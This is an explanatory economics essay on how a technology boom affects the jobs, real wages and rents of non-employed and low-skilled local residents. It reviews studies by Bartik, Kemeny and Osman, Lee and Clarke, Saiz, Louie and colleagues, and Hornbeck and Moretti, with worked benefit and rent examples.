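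Bartik counts an area as severely distressed if fewer than 74.1 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 are employed, which is 10 percentage points below his rough measure of full employment. About one in ten Americans lives in such an area. He calculates that 68 residents find work for every 100 direct jobs there, or 45 per cent of all the jobs once he includes the further jobs these lead to. He raises this to the commonly quoted 50 per cent by assuming that governments also provide training and set hiring requirements, so that figure is partly a forecast of what good policy could achieve.

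Technology firms rarely choose places like West Virginia on their own. In *Saving the Heartland*, a summary of their research, Austin and colleagues suggest that West Virginia may need stronger measures than San Francisco, such as employment credits aimed at particular places.

### Whether one job leads to another

A temporary boom could help people permanently if working for a while makes them easier to employ. They gain experience, a recent reference and contacts who hear about other jobs. Bartik argues that a one-off increase in jobs can persistently raise a distressed area's employment rate.

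The clearest evidence comes from people who lost work. Danny Yagan, whose study is excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, compared two million American workers at the same firms in different places. Those who were in harder-hit areas when the Great Recession began were 1.0 percentage point less likely to have a job in 2014. The gap remained after he accounted for local unemployment in 2014, which had by then evened out across the country. This suggests that the recession did lasting damage to the workers themselves.

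A year in a new job does not necessarily help a worker as much as a year out of work hurts. Employment rates can also stay high simply because employers keep expanding. Amior and Manning attribute lasting differences between places mainly to local demand for workers that keeps moving in the same direction for decades. If they are right, many residents would lose their jobs if the boom ended. The two explanations imply very different outcomes for a town whose technology firm closes after five years.

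### What stands in the way

Even where employers are short of staff, many non-employed residents cannot take the available jobs. Most technology firms want a degree or proven technical skill, and some of the jobs that follow, such as those in clinics and law firms, require a licence or qualification. Local workers who take the new jobs leave vacancies that others can fill, creating a vacancy chain. The chain ends if an in-migrant fills one of these vacancies, so it helps a non-employed resident only if it first reaches a job that person can do.

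Poor health can rule out full-time hours or physical work, which excludes many disabled people from cleaning and shop jobs as well as software jobs. A carer may need hours that match a school day or a relative's treatment. Someone without a car may be unable to reach a suburban office park before a shift starts. The Upjohn Institute's *Economic Distress* recommends that booming areas combine new jobs with job information, training and help with childcare and transport, because new jobs alone do little for residents without work.

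Putting an employer in a poor neighbourhood barely raises the residents' employment rate, according to Bartik, because most Americans work outside the neighbourhood where they live. Even in the Seattle area, 6.5 per cent of people live in neighbourhoods where the employment rate is at least 10 percentage points below the local average. Bartik estimates that better transport, childcare and training for such neighbourhoods can raise employment at a cost of about $103,000 per job.

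One programme Bartik describes, the Employer Resource Network, gives newly hired workers a "success coach" who helps with problems that might make them lose the job. The coach may find new childcare or talk to a supervisor about attendance. In Kalamazoo, Michigan, workers can borrow up to $1,000 for car repairs, and about 3 per cent of them need to each year. Bartik's employer runs the Kalamazoo service.

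### How much of the wage a new worker keeps

A person who starts work may lose benefits. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for disabled and older people with little money, pays a single person up to $994 a month in 2026. A recipient with no other income can earn up to $85 a month without reducing the SSI payment. Each dollar earned above that reduces the payment by 50 cents.

Suppose a disabled woman lives alone in subsidised housing and pays 30 per cent of her income in rent. She receives the full SSI payment, then finds a part-time job that pays $1,285 a month, or about $15,400 a year.

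| Each month | Without the job | With the job |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0 | $1,285 |
| SSI | $994 | $394 |
| Payroll tax | 0 | −$98 |
| Rent | −$298 | −$504 |
| Left to live on | $696 | $1,077 |

She is $381 a month better off, so she keeps about 30 cents of each dollar she earns. She may also lose some food benefits, and bus fares would come out of the $381. The job still raises what she has to live on by more than half.

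Other programmes treat earnings differently. Social Security Disability Insurance covers disabled people who have worked and paid in long enough. After a trial period, earning more than about $1,700 a month usually stops the whole payment, so a small raise can leave someone worse off. People past full retirement age keep their entire Social Security pension however much they earn.

### Training for technology jobs

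Randomised trials show that training can get some people on low incomes into technology work. Per Scholas, a charity that began in New York, trains people for jobs such as computer support. It was one of three programmes in a trial that the research group Public/Private Ventures published in 2010. Over two years, people offered training earned about 18 per cent, or roughly $4,500, more than the control group. Per Scholas later produced the largest gains of the four training providers in another trial, WorkAdvance.

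Year Up, another American charity, offers people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes in fields such as information technology and finance, followed by a six-month internship. In a trial of about 2,500 people, evaluators reported in 2018 that those offered a place were earning about 53 per cent more than the control group shortly after the programme ended.

These results apply to a selected group, because the programmes screened applicants for motivation and basic skills. Year Up also required a high-school diploma or its equivalent. Few trainees resembled the retired and disabled people who make up much of the non-employed population. Lawrence Katz and colleagues found that WorkAdvance participants gained by moving into better-paid jobs and industries, not just by being more likely to work.

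A trial of this kind compares trainees with similar people who were not offered a place, so it cannot measure the effect on everyone else in the area. A trainee might take a job that another resident would have got, which leaves total local employment unchanged. If the employer would otherwise have recruited from another city, the job goes to a resident instead of a newcomer. A trainee who leaves a shop job for a computer support job also opens a vacancy that someone without work may be able to fill.

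## Do other workers' wages keep up with local prices?

In the average American city, pay in local services has risen slightly faster than living costs as technology employment has grown. Pay has fallen behind living costs in the cities with the tightest limits on building. In Britain, the average pay of the least qualified workers fell even before accounting for housing costs.

Spending by technology staff can raise pay in local services because employers have to compete for workers. Some people might also earn more by learning skills from technology staff, though this is more likely for an accountant than for a barber. Whether these workers are better off depends on their real wage, which is pay adjusted for local prices.

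### American workers without degrees

In *Is there trickle-down from tech?*, Lee and Rodríguez-Pose (2016) studied 295 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2011. They compared each area with itself over time, so that fixed features such as climate could not distort the result, and used a shift-share instrument. Their definition of technology, which ranged from software to aerospace, covered about 4 per cent of jobs in the average area and 24 per cent in San Jose.

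The wages of people without degrees grew where technology's share of jobs grew, but the size of the effect is unclear. Lee and Rodríguez-Pose write that a 1 per cent increase in technology employment goes with a 2.9 per cent increase in these wages. That can't be right, because it would mean that one more technology job for every 2,300 workers in the average city was enough to produce the increase. The numbers in their tables make sense if they used the logarithm of technology's share of jobs. Then a 10 per cent increase in the share, say from 4.3 to 4.7 per cent of jobs, goes with a wage increase of about 0.3 per cent, or 1.8 per cent in the instrumental-variable estimate.

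Technology growth did not measurably reduce poverty. Lee and Rodríguez-Pose repeated the test at 16 income cutoffs, from half the official poverty line to twice the line. Technology growth most clearly reduced the share of families with incomes below about twice the line, or roughly $46,000 for a family of four in 2011.

Many poor families have no earner, or only a few hours of work, so higher hourly pay adds little to their income. New jobs would help them more, but the evidence that technology employment brings them such jobs was weaker. Employment among people without degrees rose with technology employment in the simpler comparison, but the effect was no longer statistically significant with the instrument. The employment measure also seems to leave out many of the people who most need work. It averages 86 per cent, far above the share of all adults without degrees who have jobs, so it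 probably covers only people who are working or looking for work. If so, a carer who took a job after not looking for one would hardly change the measure.

The poverty line does not vary with local prices. If a family's wages and rent both rise by $2,000 a year, the family may rise above the poverty line but have no more money left after rent. Adjusting for rent would probably make the results for poor families worse.

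### Pay after rent

Kemeny and Osman (2018), in *The wider impacts of high-technology employment*, studied average pay in non-tradable industries, such as shops, restaurants and clinics, in 349 metropolitan areas from 2001 to 2015. They adjusted pay using a price index for each area that combined local rents with national prices for everything else.

A 10 per cent increase in technology employment raised real wages in these industries by just over 0.1 per cent, according to *Tech Employment Drives Increased Wages…Just Like Other High-Paying Jobs*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the published article. That is roughly $36 a year for the average worker in these industries, who earned about $36,000 in 2015.

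ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, reports a much larger gain of 0.7 per cent in *A 10 percent increase in tech employment increases a city's real wages* (2018), citing a working-paper version of the same research. The published figure is more believable because it agrees with a still earlier version, Kemeny and Osman (2017), *The Wider Impacts of High-Technology Employment*. In that version, 1,000 more technology jobs raised real pay by just under $20 a year. The average area had about 14,000 technology jobs, so 10 per cent growth would add 1,400 jobs and raise real pay by less than $28 a year, again about 0.1 per cent.

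The 2017 version also shows that higher rents offset most of the gain in pay. Before the adjustment for rent, 1,000 technology jobs raised annual pay by about $80. The median area gained only about 200 technology jobs over the whole period, so the increase in most places was smaller than that. Seattle gained more than 60,000, which implies that annual pay there rose by nearly $5,000 before the adjustment and about $1,000 after it.

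Together, the two estimates imply that 1,000 technology jobs raised local living costs by roughly 0.16 per cent. In a city that gained 1,000 such jobs, a retired renter on a fixed income of $20,000 a year would lose about $30 a year in purchasing power. In Seattle, the loss would be about $1,900 a year if costs kept rising in proportion to the number of jobs.

The results varied with how easily a city could add housing. Kemeny and Osman ranked cities by how strictly they regulated building and estimated the effect of 1,000 technology jobs at different points in the ranking.

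| Strictness of building rules | Change in annual real pay per 1,000 technology jobs |
|---|---|
| Stricter than 25% of cities | +$53 |
| Median city | +$36 |
| Stricter than 75% of cities | +$16 |
| Stricter than 95% of cities | −$25 |

The gain was also smaller in cities where more of the nearby land was too steep or too wet to build on, but it fell no lower than zero. In 2015, non-tradable workers in San Jose had the highest average pay of any area in the study, and those in San Francisco had the third highest. After adjustment for local prices, San Jose ranked 93rd and San Francisco 92nd.

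Non-tradable industries include doctors' surgeries as well as dry cleaners, so the average could hide losses among the lowest paid. But Kemeny and Osman found no clear relationship between how well an industry paid and how much its pay rose. To check whether schools and hospitals were raising pay simply to stop staff from leaving for technology firms, they also left out education, healthcare and the arts. The results barely changed, which suggests that wages rose because the newcomers were buying more local services.

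The two versions of Kemeny and Osman's study differ on whether technology growth affects local service pay differently from growth in other tradable industries. In 2017, they reported that growth in other tradable industries had no effect on this pay. In the published article, the effects of technology and other tradable industries were not significantly different. Technology had a modest advantage only when they excluded other high-paying industries, particularly finance and insurance, from the comparison. High pay in the new jobs may therefore matter more than whether the jobs are in technology, as Osman and Kemeny's later work on job creation also suggests.

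### More jobs and lower average pay in Britain

Lee and Clarke (2019), in *Do low-skilled workers gain from high-tech employment growth?*, measured both jobs and pay in 182 British labour markets from 2009 to 2015. They defined the technology sector as digital firms plus industries in which more than 15 per cent of staff worked in science, engineering or similar occupations. This sector provided just under 7 per cent of jobs.

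The researchers divided people aged 18 to 64 into three equal groups by qualifications. The "low-skilled" third had poor results in the exams that English pupils take at about 16, or no qualifications. The "mid-skilled" third had better school results, but most had no degree. The wage figures for both groups exclude people who worked in technology.

Every ten new technology jobs led to about seven jobs in local services and construction, and low-skilled workers took about six of the seven. Every ten new digital jobs led to about six extra local jobs, compared with twelve for the other technology industries, though the digital estimate is only weakly significant. Lee and Clarke also tried using the location of art and design schools founded before the First World War as an instrument, reasoning that these schools left behind technical skills that still attract technology firms. This instrument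 gave an estimate of about 18 to 21 extra jobs for every ten, which they treat as an upper limit.

Average pay rose for one group and fell for the other. The table shows the effect of a 10 per cent increase in technology employment on real hourly pay, calculated from Lee and Clarke's estimates. The ranges come from two methods, one using the change over the whole period and the other using year-to-year changes.

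| Group | Adjusted for national prices | Adjusted for local housing costs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled | −0.8% to −1.6% | −0.9% to −1.7% |
| Mid-skilled | +2.0% to +2.9% | +2.0% to +2.7% |

Housing costs made only a small difference. Prices rose quickly around London but much less in most other places, and the average covers all these areas. The measure is also rough because Britain had no official figures for local private rents. Lee and Clarke instead used the sale price of homes per square metre, which was not available for Scotland.

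### How an average can fall when nobody's pay does

Suppose 100 low-skilled workers in a town earn an average of £10 an hour. A technology firm arrives, and ten low-skilled residents who had no job find work in cafés and shops at £7 an hour. The average wage falls by 2.7 per cent, to £9.73, although nobody takes a pay cut. The total hourly pay of low-skilled residents rises from £1,000 to £1,070.

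The ten people who found work gain £7 an hour, less any benefits they lose. The fall in the average means only that their new jobs pay less than the typical job held by someone with similar qualifications.

Lee and Clarke believe this happened in Britain. They also considered another explanation, in which technology firms push out factories and low-skilled workers move from manufacturing into worse-paid services. Such a shift would have lowered their average wage, because low-skilled workers in tradable industries earned about £0.86 an hour more in 2015 than those in non-tradable ones. But where technology grew, low-skilled employment rose in services and did not fall in tradable industries. Lee and Clarke conclude that low-skilled people gained overall.

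But the mix of workers probably can't explain the whole fall. Suppose an area has 100,000 jobs, including 7,000 in technology and 25,000 held by low-skilled workers. If technology employment grows by 10 per cent, the area gains 700 technology jobs and, on Lee and Clarke's estimates, about 400 low-skilled service jobs. The people who fill those service jobs would make up only 1.6 per cent of low-skilled workers. They would have to work for nothing to lower average pay by 1.6 per cent. To lower it by 0.8 per cent, they would have to earn about half the usual pay, which is unlikely given the minimum wage.

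The estimates have wide margins of error, so the true fall may be smaller. Some of the better-paid low-skilled workers may also have taken technology jobs, which would remove them from the wage figures. Or pay for existing low-skilled workers may have grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Lee and Clarke did not follow the same people over time, so they could not test whether existing workers kept their pay.

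The period was also unusual because Britain was recovering from the financial crisis and many people were looking for work. Employers could fill vacancies without raising pay, which helps explain why low-skilled workers got a large share of the jobs and why wages were weak.

Average pay can also overstate wage growth when the mix of workers changes. Suppose half of the town's 100 workers earn £8 an hour and the other half £12, and ten of the lower-paid workers leave because they can't afford the rent. The average rises from £10 to £10.22 without anyone getting a raise.

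### Which jobs help people without degrees

Technology firms mostly create well-paid jobs that require a degree. In *Mismatch in Local Labor Markets*, Bartik (2022) asked whether other kinds of jobs would do more for less-educated residents. He divided occupations into high, middle and low groups by pay and required education, and estimated how demand for each group affected employment rates, real wages and real earnings.

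Growth in middle-paid jobs brought the largest benefits, especially to people without a four-year degree. Growth in high-paid jobs often left less-educated workers worse off, partly because it raised local prices. Growth in low-paid jobs sometimes helped less-educated workers and sometimes hurt graduates.

Upjohn Institute's *Mid-wage jobs a sweet spot for boosting community residents' earnings* (2022) attributes the pattern to which jobs residents can get and how much those jobs pay. People without degrees can get many middle-paid jobs, including much factory work, and these pay enough to raise their earnings noticeably. They can seldom get high-paid jobs, so newcomers often fill these and then compete for housing. They can get low-paid jobs, but these don't pay enough to change average earnings much.

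In areas where most people already had jobs, less-educated workers lost more from growth in high-paid jobs and gained more from growth in low-paid ones. When few local people are looking for work, an employer has to offer more to hire a cleaner, and a software firm has to recruit engineers from elsewhere, whose arrival pushes up rents.

Bartik gave preliminary figures in a conference presentation seven months before the final report, *Occupation Demand Shocks and Mismatch in Local Labor Markets* (2022). They give an idea of the scale. He compared 2000 with 2015–2019 in 371 commuting zones, which held 96 per cent of the American population. His shift-share measure of demand also took account of each industry's national mix of occupations. The table shows how real earnings changed for people without a four-year degree when demand added jobs equal to 1 per cent of local employment. Asterisks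 mark statistically significant results.

| Type of new job | Area with a low employment rate | Typical area | Area with a high employment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-paid | +0.3% | −0.9% | −1.9%* |
| Middle-paid | +1.3% | +1.6%* | +1.8%* |
| Low-paid | −0.5% | +1.4% | +2.7%* |

Employers create a mix of high-, middle- and low-paid jobs. In software publishing, about 81 per cent of jobs were high-paid, 18 per cent middle-paid and 1 per cent low-paid. In car making, the shares were 27, 56 and 17 per cent. With these shares, the estimates for a typical area imply that software growth equal to 1 per cent of local jobs would reduce the real earnings of people without degrees by about 0.4 per cent, while the same growth in car making would raise them by about 0.9 per cent. The software figure is very uncertain because the estimate for high-paid jobs in a typical area is not statistically significant.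 The contrast fits Hornbeck and Moretti's finding that productivity growth in manufacturing raised the earnings of less-skilled workers more than those of skilled workers.

A technology boom need not leave workers without degrees with lower real earnings than before. Between 2000 and 2015–2019, their real earnings rose relative to those of similar Americans by 2.4 per cent in the San Francisco area and 8.1 per cent in the Seattle area. Graduates gained more, at 11.8 per cent in the San Francisco area and 12.0 per cent in the Seattle area. These figures reflect everything that happened in the two areas, including growth in other industries, so they don't contradict Bartik's estimates.

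It is difficult to attract middle-paid jobs instead because there are fewer of them. Their share of American employment fell from 31 per cent in 2000 to 25 per cent in 2015–2019, largely because manufacturing declined and many other industries replaced clerical and production jobs with professional ones.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers grouped workers. Lee and Rodríguez-Pose put nearly everyone without a degree into one group, and the group's average pay rose. Lee and Clarke split similar workers into two groups and found that pay rose for the better qualified and fell for the rest. Pay within the American group could have diverged in the same way, which would also explain why families near twice the poverty line gained and families below the poverty line did not.

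Prices explain more of the difference between the two studies. Lee and Rodríguez-Pose do not adjust wages for local rents, which absorbed most of the rise in pay in Kemeny and Osman's data. But Kemeny and Osman's adjustment is coarse. They assume that only housing costs differ between cities, although busy restaurants and nurseries may raise their prices too. They also use one rent for a whole metropolitan area, which may not reflect what a family pays in a neighbourhood that has become fashionable.

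The choice of price index can matter even more in studies that only compare pay before and after a boom. UCLA Anderson Review's *Does a Rising Tide of High-Wage Tech Jobs Really Lift All Boats?* reports the economist William Yu's finding that most low-skilled American workers lost $2,000 to $3,000 a year in real pay between 2010 and 2018. Yu used national prices, so the true loss was probably larger in cities with fast-rising rents. But real pay for low-skilled workers fell in every metropolitan area he studied, whether or not technology was growing there, so his results are weak evidence that technology caused the fall.

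Bartik's results are more negative than Kemeny and Osman's partly because he measured something narrower. He estimated the effect of high-paid jobs while holding demand for other jobs constant, but a technology firm also employs some receptionists and technicians. He also looked at change over more than 15 years. Kemeny and Osman, like Lee and Rodríguez-Pose, used year-to-year changes, and a year may be too short for all the newcomers to arrive and for rents to catch up.

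All four studies compare places rather than track individual workers, so a worker who moves away drops out of the local average. Kemeny and Osman partly addressed this by repeating their analysis for wider regions, which would include workers who had moved to cheaper towns nearby. The results were almost the same, which is some reassurance about short moves but not about people who left the region.

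Researchers in Italy have used records of individual workers to deal with this problem. As skilled tradable industries grew, people worked more days in local services and became less likely to leave the area. Pay appeared to rise as well, but once the researchers accounted for more productive workers moving in, they found no significant effect on wages. House prices rose, so real wages fell. Italian pay responds less to local conditions than American pay does, so the result may not apply to the United States. But if productive workers also move to American technology centres, some of the wage gains that Lee and Rodríguez-Pose found may reflect newcomers' higher pay rather than raises for people who already lived there.

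## How do higher wages turn into higher rents?

Rents rise when demand for homes grows faster than builders can add them. The same growth in demand could raise rents more than twice as much in a city where building is difficult as in one where it is easy, although economists disagree about how much American cities differ. Higher rents hurt tenants on fixed incomes, but most retired Americans own their homes.

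### From demand to rent

A technology boom increases demand for housing because newcomers need homes and residents who get raises look for larger or better ones. If newcomers increase the number of households by 3 per cent, and raises make existing residents want 2 per cent more housing, demand at the old rents grows by about 5 per cent.

There are not yet 5 per cent more homes, so landlords can charge more. Higher rents encourage developers to build. They also push tenants to take smaller flats, share with others or leave the city. Rents stop rising once the new homes and the cutting back together make up the 5 per cent:

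rise in rent (%) = rise in housing demand (%) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The housing supply elasticity is the percentage by which the housing stock grows when prices rise by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which people reduce the housing they use when rents rise by 1 per cent. If the demand elasticity is 0.7, a 5 per cent rise in demand raises rents by about 3.6 per cent where the supply elasticity is 0.7, and by about 1.4 per cent where it is 3.

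In the first city, builders meet half of the new demand. Residents make up the other half by using less housing than they otherwise would, and those with the least money are likely to give up the most. In the second city, builders meet about four-fifths of the new demand.

Building also takes time. In the first year or so, when hardly any new homes are ready, the supply elasticity is close to zero everywhere. The formula then gives a rent rise of about 7 per cent in both cities.

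### Where it is hard to build

Saiz (2010) estimated supply elasticities for American metropolitan areas using satellite data on how much land near each city is unsuitable for building, a survey of local building rules, and population size. The table shows the formula's results for some of his estimates, again with a 5 per cent rise in demand and a demand elasticity of 0.7.

| Metropolitan area | Supply elasticity | Rise in rent |
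|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.66 | 3.7% |
| San Jose | 0.76 | 3.4% |
| Boston | 0.86 | 3.2% |
| Seattle | 0.88 | 3.2% |
| Average, weighted by population | 1.75 | 2.0% |
| Raleigh–Durham | 2.11 | 1.8% |
| Austin | 3.00 | 1.4% |

In these estimates, the amount of usable land affects the elasticity of housing supply more than building rules do. In a metropolitan area of a million people with average rules, the elasticity is 2.45 if 9 per cent of the nearby land is unusable and 1.25 if 38 per cent is. A similar move from fairly loose to fairly strict rules lowers it only from 1.76 to 1.38.

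But scarce land also leads to stricter building rules. Saiz found that cities regulated building more tightly if they were short of land and growing, or if their homes were already expensive. In Charleston, West Virginia, 71 per cent of the surrounding area is unsuitable for building, a larger share than in most coastal cities, but the rules are loose because few people have been trying to move there. A technology boom may therefore lead to stricter rules and worsen the housing shortage it causes, since owners of expensive homes have more to lose from new building.

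Saiz's elasticities describe house prices, which respond more strongly to demand than rents do. In Hornbeck and Moretti's data, rents rose about 60 per cent as much as home values. Adjusting for this lowers the two rent increases in the first example, from 3.6 to 2.7 per cent and from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent.

### Do cities really differ so much?

In *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) dispute the usual account. They sorted metropolitan areas by four measures of how hard it is to build, including Saiz's, and compared how housing responded as local incomes grew between 2000 and 2020. For the same growth in total income, prices, rents, population and the number of homes grew as fast in cities where building is difficult as in those where it is easy. The estimated supply elasticity was about one in both groups. If that is right,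 a 5 per cent rise in demand would raise rents by about 2.9 per cent in both San Francisco and Austin.

Furth objects that total income is a poor measure of demand because it depends on housing supply. A city that builds few homes cannot take in many workers. Furth also argues that the comparison should cover only very large cities. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie and colleagues reject the first objection. They argue that even if few workers can move in, the way prices and the number of homes change together still shows how readily builders respond.

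The finding could still be wrong if something else made building easier in cities where it is difficult, just as demand there grew. Louie and colleagues think this unlikely, because San Francisco's builders would have had to improve faster than Austin's for decades. They also got the same result when they looked at the spread of remote work after 2019, which raised demand for reasons unrelated to construction.

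The older estimates may also be out of date. Saiz used changes in housing between 1970 and 2000, when Sunbelt cities such as Atlanta and Dallas were building very fast. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) report in *America's Housing Supply Problem* that construction in these cities has since slowed and become more like that elsewhere. They calculate that the country would have 15 million more homes if the stock had grown as fast from 2000 to 2020 as in the previous two decades. Such a change fits the theoretical argument in *Why We Still Don't Know Much About Housing Supply Elasticity* (Broxterman, Liu and Yezer, 2019) that supply becomes less elastic as a city grows.

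A citywide average can also hide large differences between neighbourhoods. Baum-Snow and Han (2024) found in *The Microgeography of Housing Supply* that supply elasticities vary more within metropolitan areas than between them, and are higher further from the centre, where more land is empty. The average neighbourhood's elasticity is only 0.3 for the number of homes and 0.5 for floor space. Their 2020 draft put the floor space figure at 3.0, which suggests that these estimates depend heavily on the method.

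Whether demand comes from raises or from newcomers may also matter. A letter from the San Francisco branch of America's central bank found that growth in average income goes with higher house prices and almost no extra homes, while population growth goes with more homes. Erdmann quotes this main result in *GIGO from the San Francisco Fed*, which criticises the letter. Louie and colleagues suggest in a 2026 revision of their paper that people demand better housing as well as more of it, which could explain the result. A household that gets a raise may outbid others for a nicer flat without giving anyone a reason to build another.

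Construction still matters. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Louie and colleagues say that their results concern differences between cities, and that prices and quantities depend on supply as much as on demand. The formula still works as a rough guide, but the difference between San Francisco and Austin may be much smaller than Saiz's figures imply.

### What happened after factories became more productive

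Hornbeck and Moretti used confidential records of American factories to compare output with the labour, equipment and materials that went into it. They then followed wages and housing costs for up to 30 years. Their estimates of local wages and rents do not rely on supply elasticities. The table shows the effect of a 1 per cent rise in a city's manufacturing productivity during the 1980s.

| Effect on | By 1990 | By 2000 | By 2010 |
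|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.4% | +4.2% | +4.0% |
| Earnings | +0.9% | +1.5% | +1.5% |
| Rents | +1.0% | +1.5% | +1.1% |
| Home values | +1.7% | +2.5% | +3.1% |
| Working renters' purchasing power | +0.4% | +0.6% | +0.9% |

Employment grew much more than earnings, so most of the new demand for housing probably came from newcomers rather than from raises. Rents seem to have eased after 2000, as they would if builders were catching up, but the change is well within the margin of error.

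These are conservative estimates, made with the instrument based on national productivity trends in each industry. Estimates made with the instruments based on patents, exports and share prices range from 1.9 to 2.3 per cent for the rise in rents by 2000, and from 1.7 to 2.3 per cent for the rise in earnings.

Hornbeck and Moretti also compared cities using Saiz's estimates of housing supply elasticity. Rents rose by 2.3 per cent where supply was less elastic than average and by 1.2 per cent where it was more elastic. The gap is about what the standard view would predict, but it is not statistically significant, so it does little to settle the argument with Louie and colleagues.

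Workers without degrees gained more than graduates did. The next table gives the effects by 2000.

| Effect on | High school or less | Four years of college or more |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +3.2% | +5.8% |
| Earnings | +1.2% | +0.9% |
| Renters' purchasing power | +0.4% | +0.3% (not statistically significant) |
| Homeowners' purchasing power | +0.9% to +1.4% | +0.6% to +1.0% |

Graduates move between cities more readily, and the arrival of more of them held down graduates' pay. Workers with less schooling tend to stay where they are, so employers had to offer more to attract them. The difference in earnings was statistically significant in 1990 but not in 2000. Owning a home mattered more than education. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Who Gains When a City Has a Productivity Spurt?* (2018), less-skilled local workers who own their homes gained the most.

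### Gains in other cities

To measure the gains in the places that workers leave, Hornbeck and Moretti calculated how many workers each boom attracted and used migration records from 1975 to 1980 to estimate where they came from. They estimated, for example, that Houston's productivity growth in the 1980s drew about 86,000 workers by 2000, including around 4,600 from Dallas (0.5 per cent of its workforce) and 3,200 from Austin (3.1 per cent).

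Growth in one city has only a tiny effect on any other. Houston's growth raised annual earnings in the average other city by about $9 per worker and lowered annual rents by about $8. But every city receives small gains from many others, and together these gains make up 38 per cent of the total increase in workers' purchasing power. Graduates got more than half of their gain this way, compared with about a third for less-educated workers, because graduates are more likely to move away, which makes the graduates who stay scarcer.

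The same figures give a rough estimate of the effect on renters without jobs. By 2000, productivity growth in the average working renter's own city had raised annual housing costs by $1,286 and the cost of other local goods by $900, in 2017 dollars. Growth elsewhere had lowered them by $1,059 and $741. Someone with the same spending and a fixed income would have been about $390 a year worse off after both effects, or nearly $2,200 worse off counting only growth in their own city. This national average combines large losses in booming cities with gains in the places that workers left. In Chicago Booth's *Who Benefits Most from Productivity Growth?*, Hornbeck describes the pattern as a change in which cities are expensive, with little effect on the national cost of living.

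The gains elsewhere are less certain than the local effects because Hornbeck and Moretti did not observe those gains directly. They assumed workers would come from the same places as earlier migrants, and that employers everywhere would respond to a smaller workforce in a standard way. They also used Saiz's elasticities to calculate how far rents would fall, so the dispute over those elasticities affects these estimates too.

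The dollar figures and the breakdown by education come from a 2019 version. The main conclusions have changed little since Hornbeck and Moretti (2018), *Who Benefits From Productivity Growth?*, but the emphasis has shifted. The 2018 abstract reported that higher living costs largely offset renters' gains, and gave the 38 per cent figure. The abstract of the 2024 journal article gives no such figure and does not compare renters with owners. It emphasises that local workers gain even after paying more for housing, and that gains in other cities go disproportionately to graduates.

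### Why a software boom may be different

Hornbeck and Moretti chose manufacturing because it employed 20 million Americans at the time, sold mostly to customers elsewhere and had good records of inputs and outputs. Their measure of productivity also doesn't favour any particular kind of worker. A software or AI company mainly hires graduates, who are the most willing to move, so renters without degrees could face a similar rise in housing costs but a smaller pay rise or none.

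San Jose is the closest case in the data to a technology boom, since many of its factories made computers and electronics. Productivity there rose by 16.4 per cent in the 1980s. If this had the average effect found across all cities, it would have raised annual earnings by about $11,800 per worker by 2000 and annual housing costs by about $4,000. A renter with a fixed income and a typical budget would have lost nearly 14 per cent of their purchasing power. The loss may have been larger, because building in San Jose is difficult.

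### Four households without a job

The rent increases of 3.6 and 1.4 per cent affect four non-employed households quite differently. The rents and home value in the table are invented.

| Household | Monthly income | Monthly rent | Loss where supply is scarce | Loss where supply is ample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired owner without a mortgage | $2,070 | None | None; home gains $14,300 | None; home gains $5,400 |
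| Disabled renter on SSI | $994 | $600 for a room | $21 a month | $8 a month |
| Unemployed renter | $1,950 | $1,200 | $43 a month | $16 a month |
| Disabled tenant who pays 30% of income | $994 | $298 | None, or up to $50 a month with a voucher | None, or up to $19 a month with a voucher |

The retired owner receives roughly the average Social Security pension and has a house worth $400,000. If its price rises in line with rents, the owner's paper gain in the first city equals about seven months' pension.

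The disabled renter has $394 left each month after paying for the room. In the first city, the rent increase takes more than 5 per cent of that. The government raises SSI every January in line with a national consumer price index. In 2026 the full payment for a single person went up by 2.8 per cent, or $27. Some states add a supplement, but few people get enough from it to cover a large local rent increase.

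Unemployment benefit depends on past wages, up to a maximum that each state sets. In most states it lasts at most 26 weeks, and the weekly amount usually stays the same throughout a claim. The unemployed renter is the only one of the four likely to gain from new vacancies. If a job would leave her $1,000 a month better off, the boom would have to raise her chance of having one by about 4 percentage points to offset the higher rent in the first city.

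A tenant in public housing who pays 30 per cent of income is fully protected from rising rents, because the rent changes only when the income does. A housing voucher, which helps a tenant pay a private landlord, gives less protection. The tenant pays about 30 per cent of income and the local housing agency pays the rest, up to a ceiling. The agency usually sets the ceiling at 90 to 110 per cent of the "fair market rent", a federal estimate for each area. That estimate is normally set so that 40 per cent of comparable homes cost less.

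The federal government updates fair market rents every year, but it relies partly on survey data that are a few years old, so the ceiling can lag behind actual rents in a boom. Suppose the voucher tenant's flat costs $1,400 a month, exactly the ceiling, and the landlord raises the rent by 3.6 per cent. Until the agency raises the ceiling, the tenant pays the whole extra $50. That would take 7 per cent of the $696 she has left after rent, a larger share than the unsubsidised SSI renter loses.

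Only about one in four eligible American households gets federal help with rent. When a boom raises rents, each voucher costs more, so agencies can help fewer people unless Congress adds money.

### Who receives the higher rent

About 65 per cent of American households own their home, including nearly four in five of those headed by someone aged 65 or over. Since retired people are the largest group without jobs, a local rent rise adds to the wealth of many non-employed people. The losses fall on the minority who rent, who tend to have less money to begin with.

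Where landlords live affects how much of the gain from higher rents stays in the area. In an official survey for 2018, individuals owned about 72 per cent of rental properties but only about 41 per cent of rental units, because companies and other organisations own most of the large buildings. A company's profits go to its shareholders, who could live anywhere.

In a town with 10,000 rented homes at $1,500 a month, a 3.6 per cent rise in rent would cost tenants about $6.4 million a year. If half of the landlords live elsewhere, $3.2 million of this leaves the town. Tenants who pay more rent have less to spend in local shops. If they would have spent half of the $6.4 million on local services, and half of that would have gone to wages, the lost spending would have paid for 40 jobs at $40,000 a year. Landlords who live in town would replace only 20 of those jobs if they spent their share in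 the same way. The job multipliers that researchers measure already include such losses.

Most of the gain goes to whoever owns the property when buyers realise that rents will rise. Anyone who buys later pays a price that reflects the higher rent, so a new landlord may earn no more than an ordinary return. Young residents who hoped to buy a first home lose in the same way as tenants.

Homeowners across the country gain much less, on average, than those in a single boom town. Hornbeck and Moretti calculate that growth in working homeowners' own cities raised the annual rental value of their homes by an average of $1,685, but growth in other cities lowered it by $1,370, leaving a net gain of $315.

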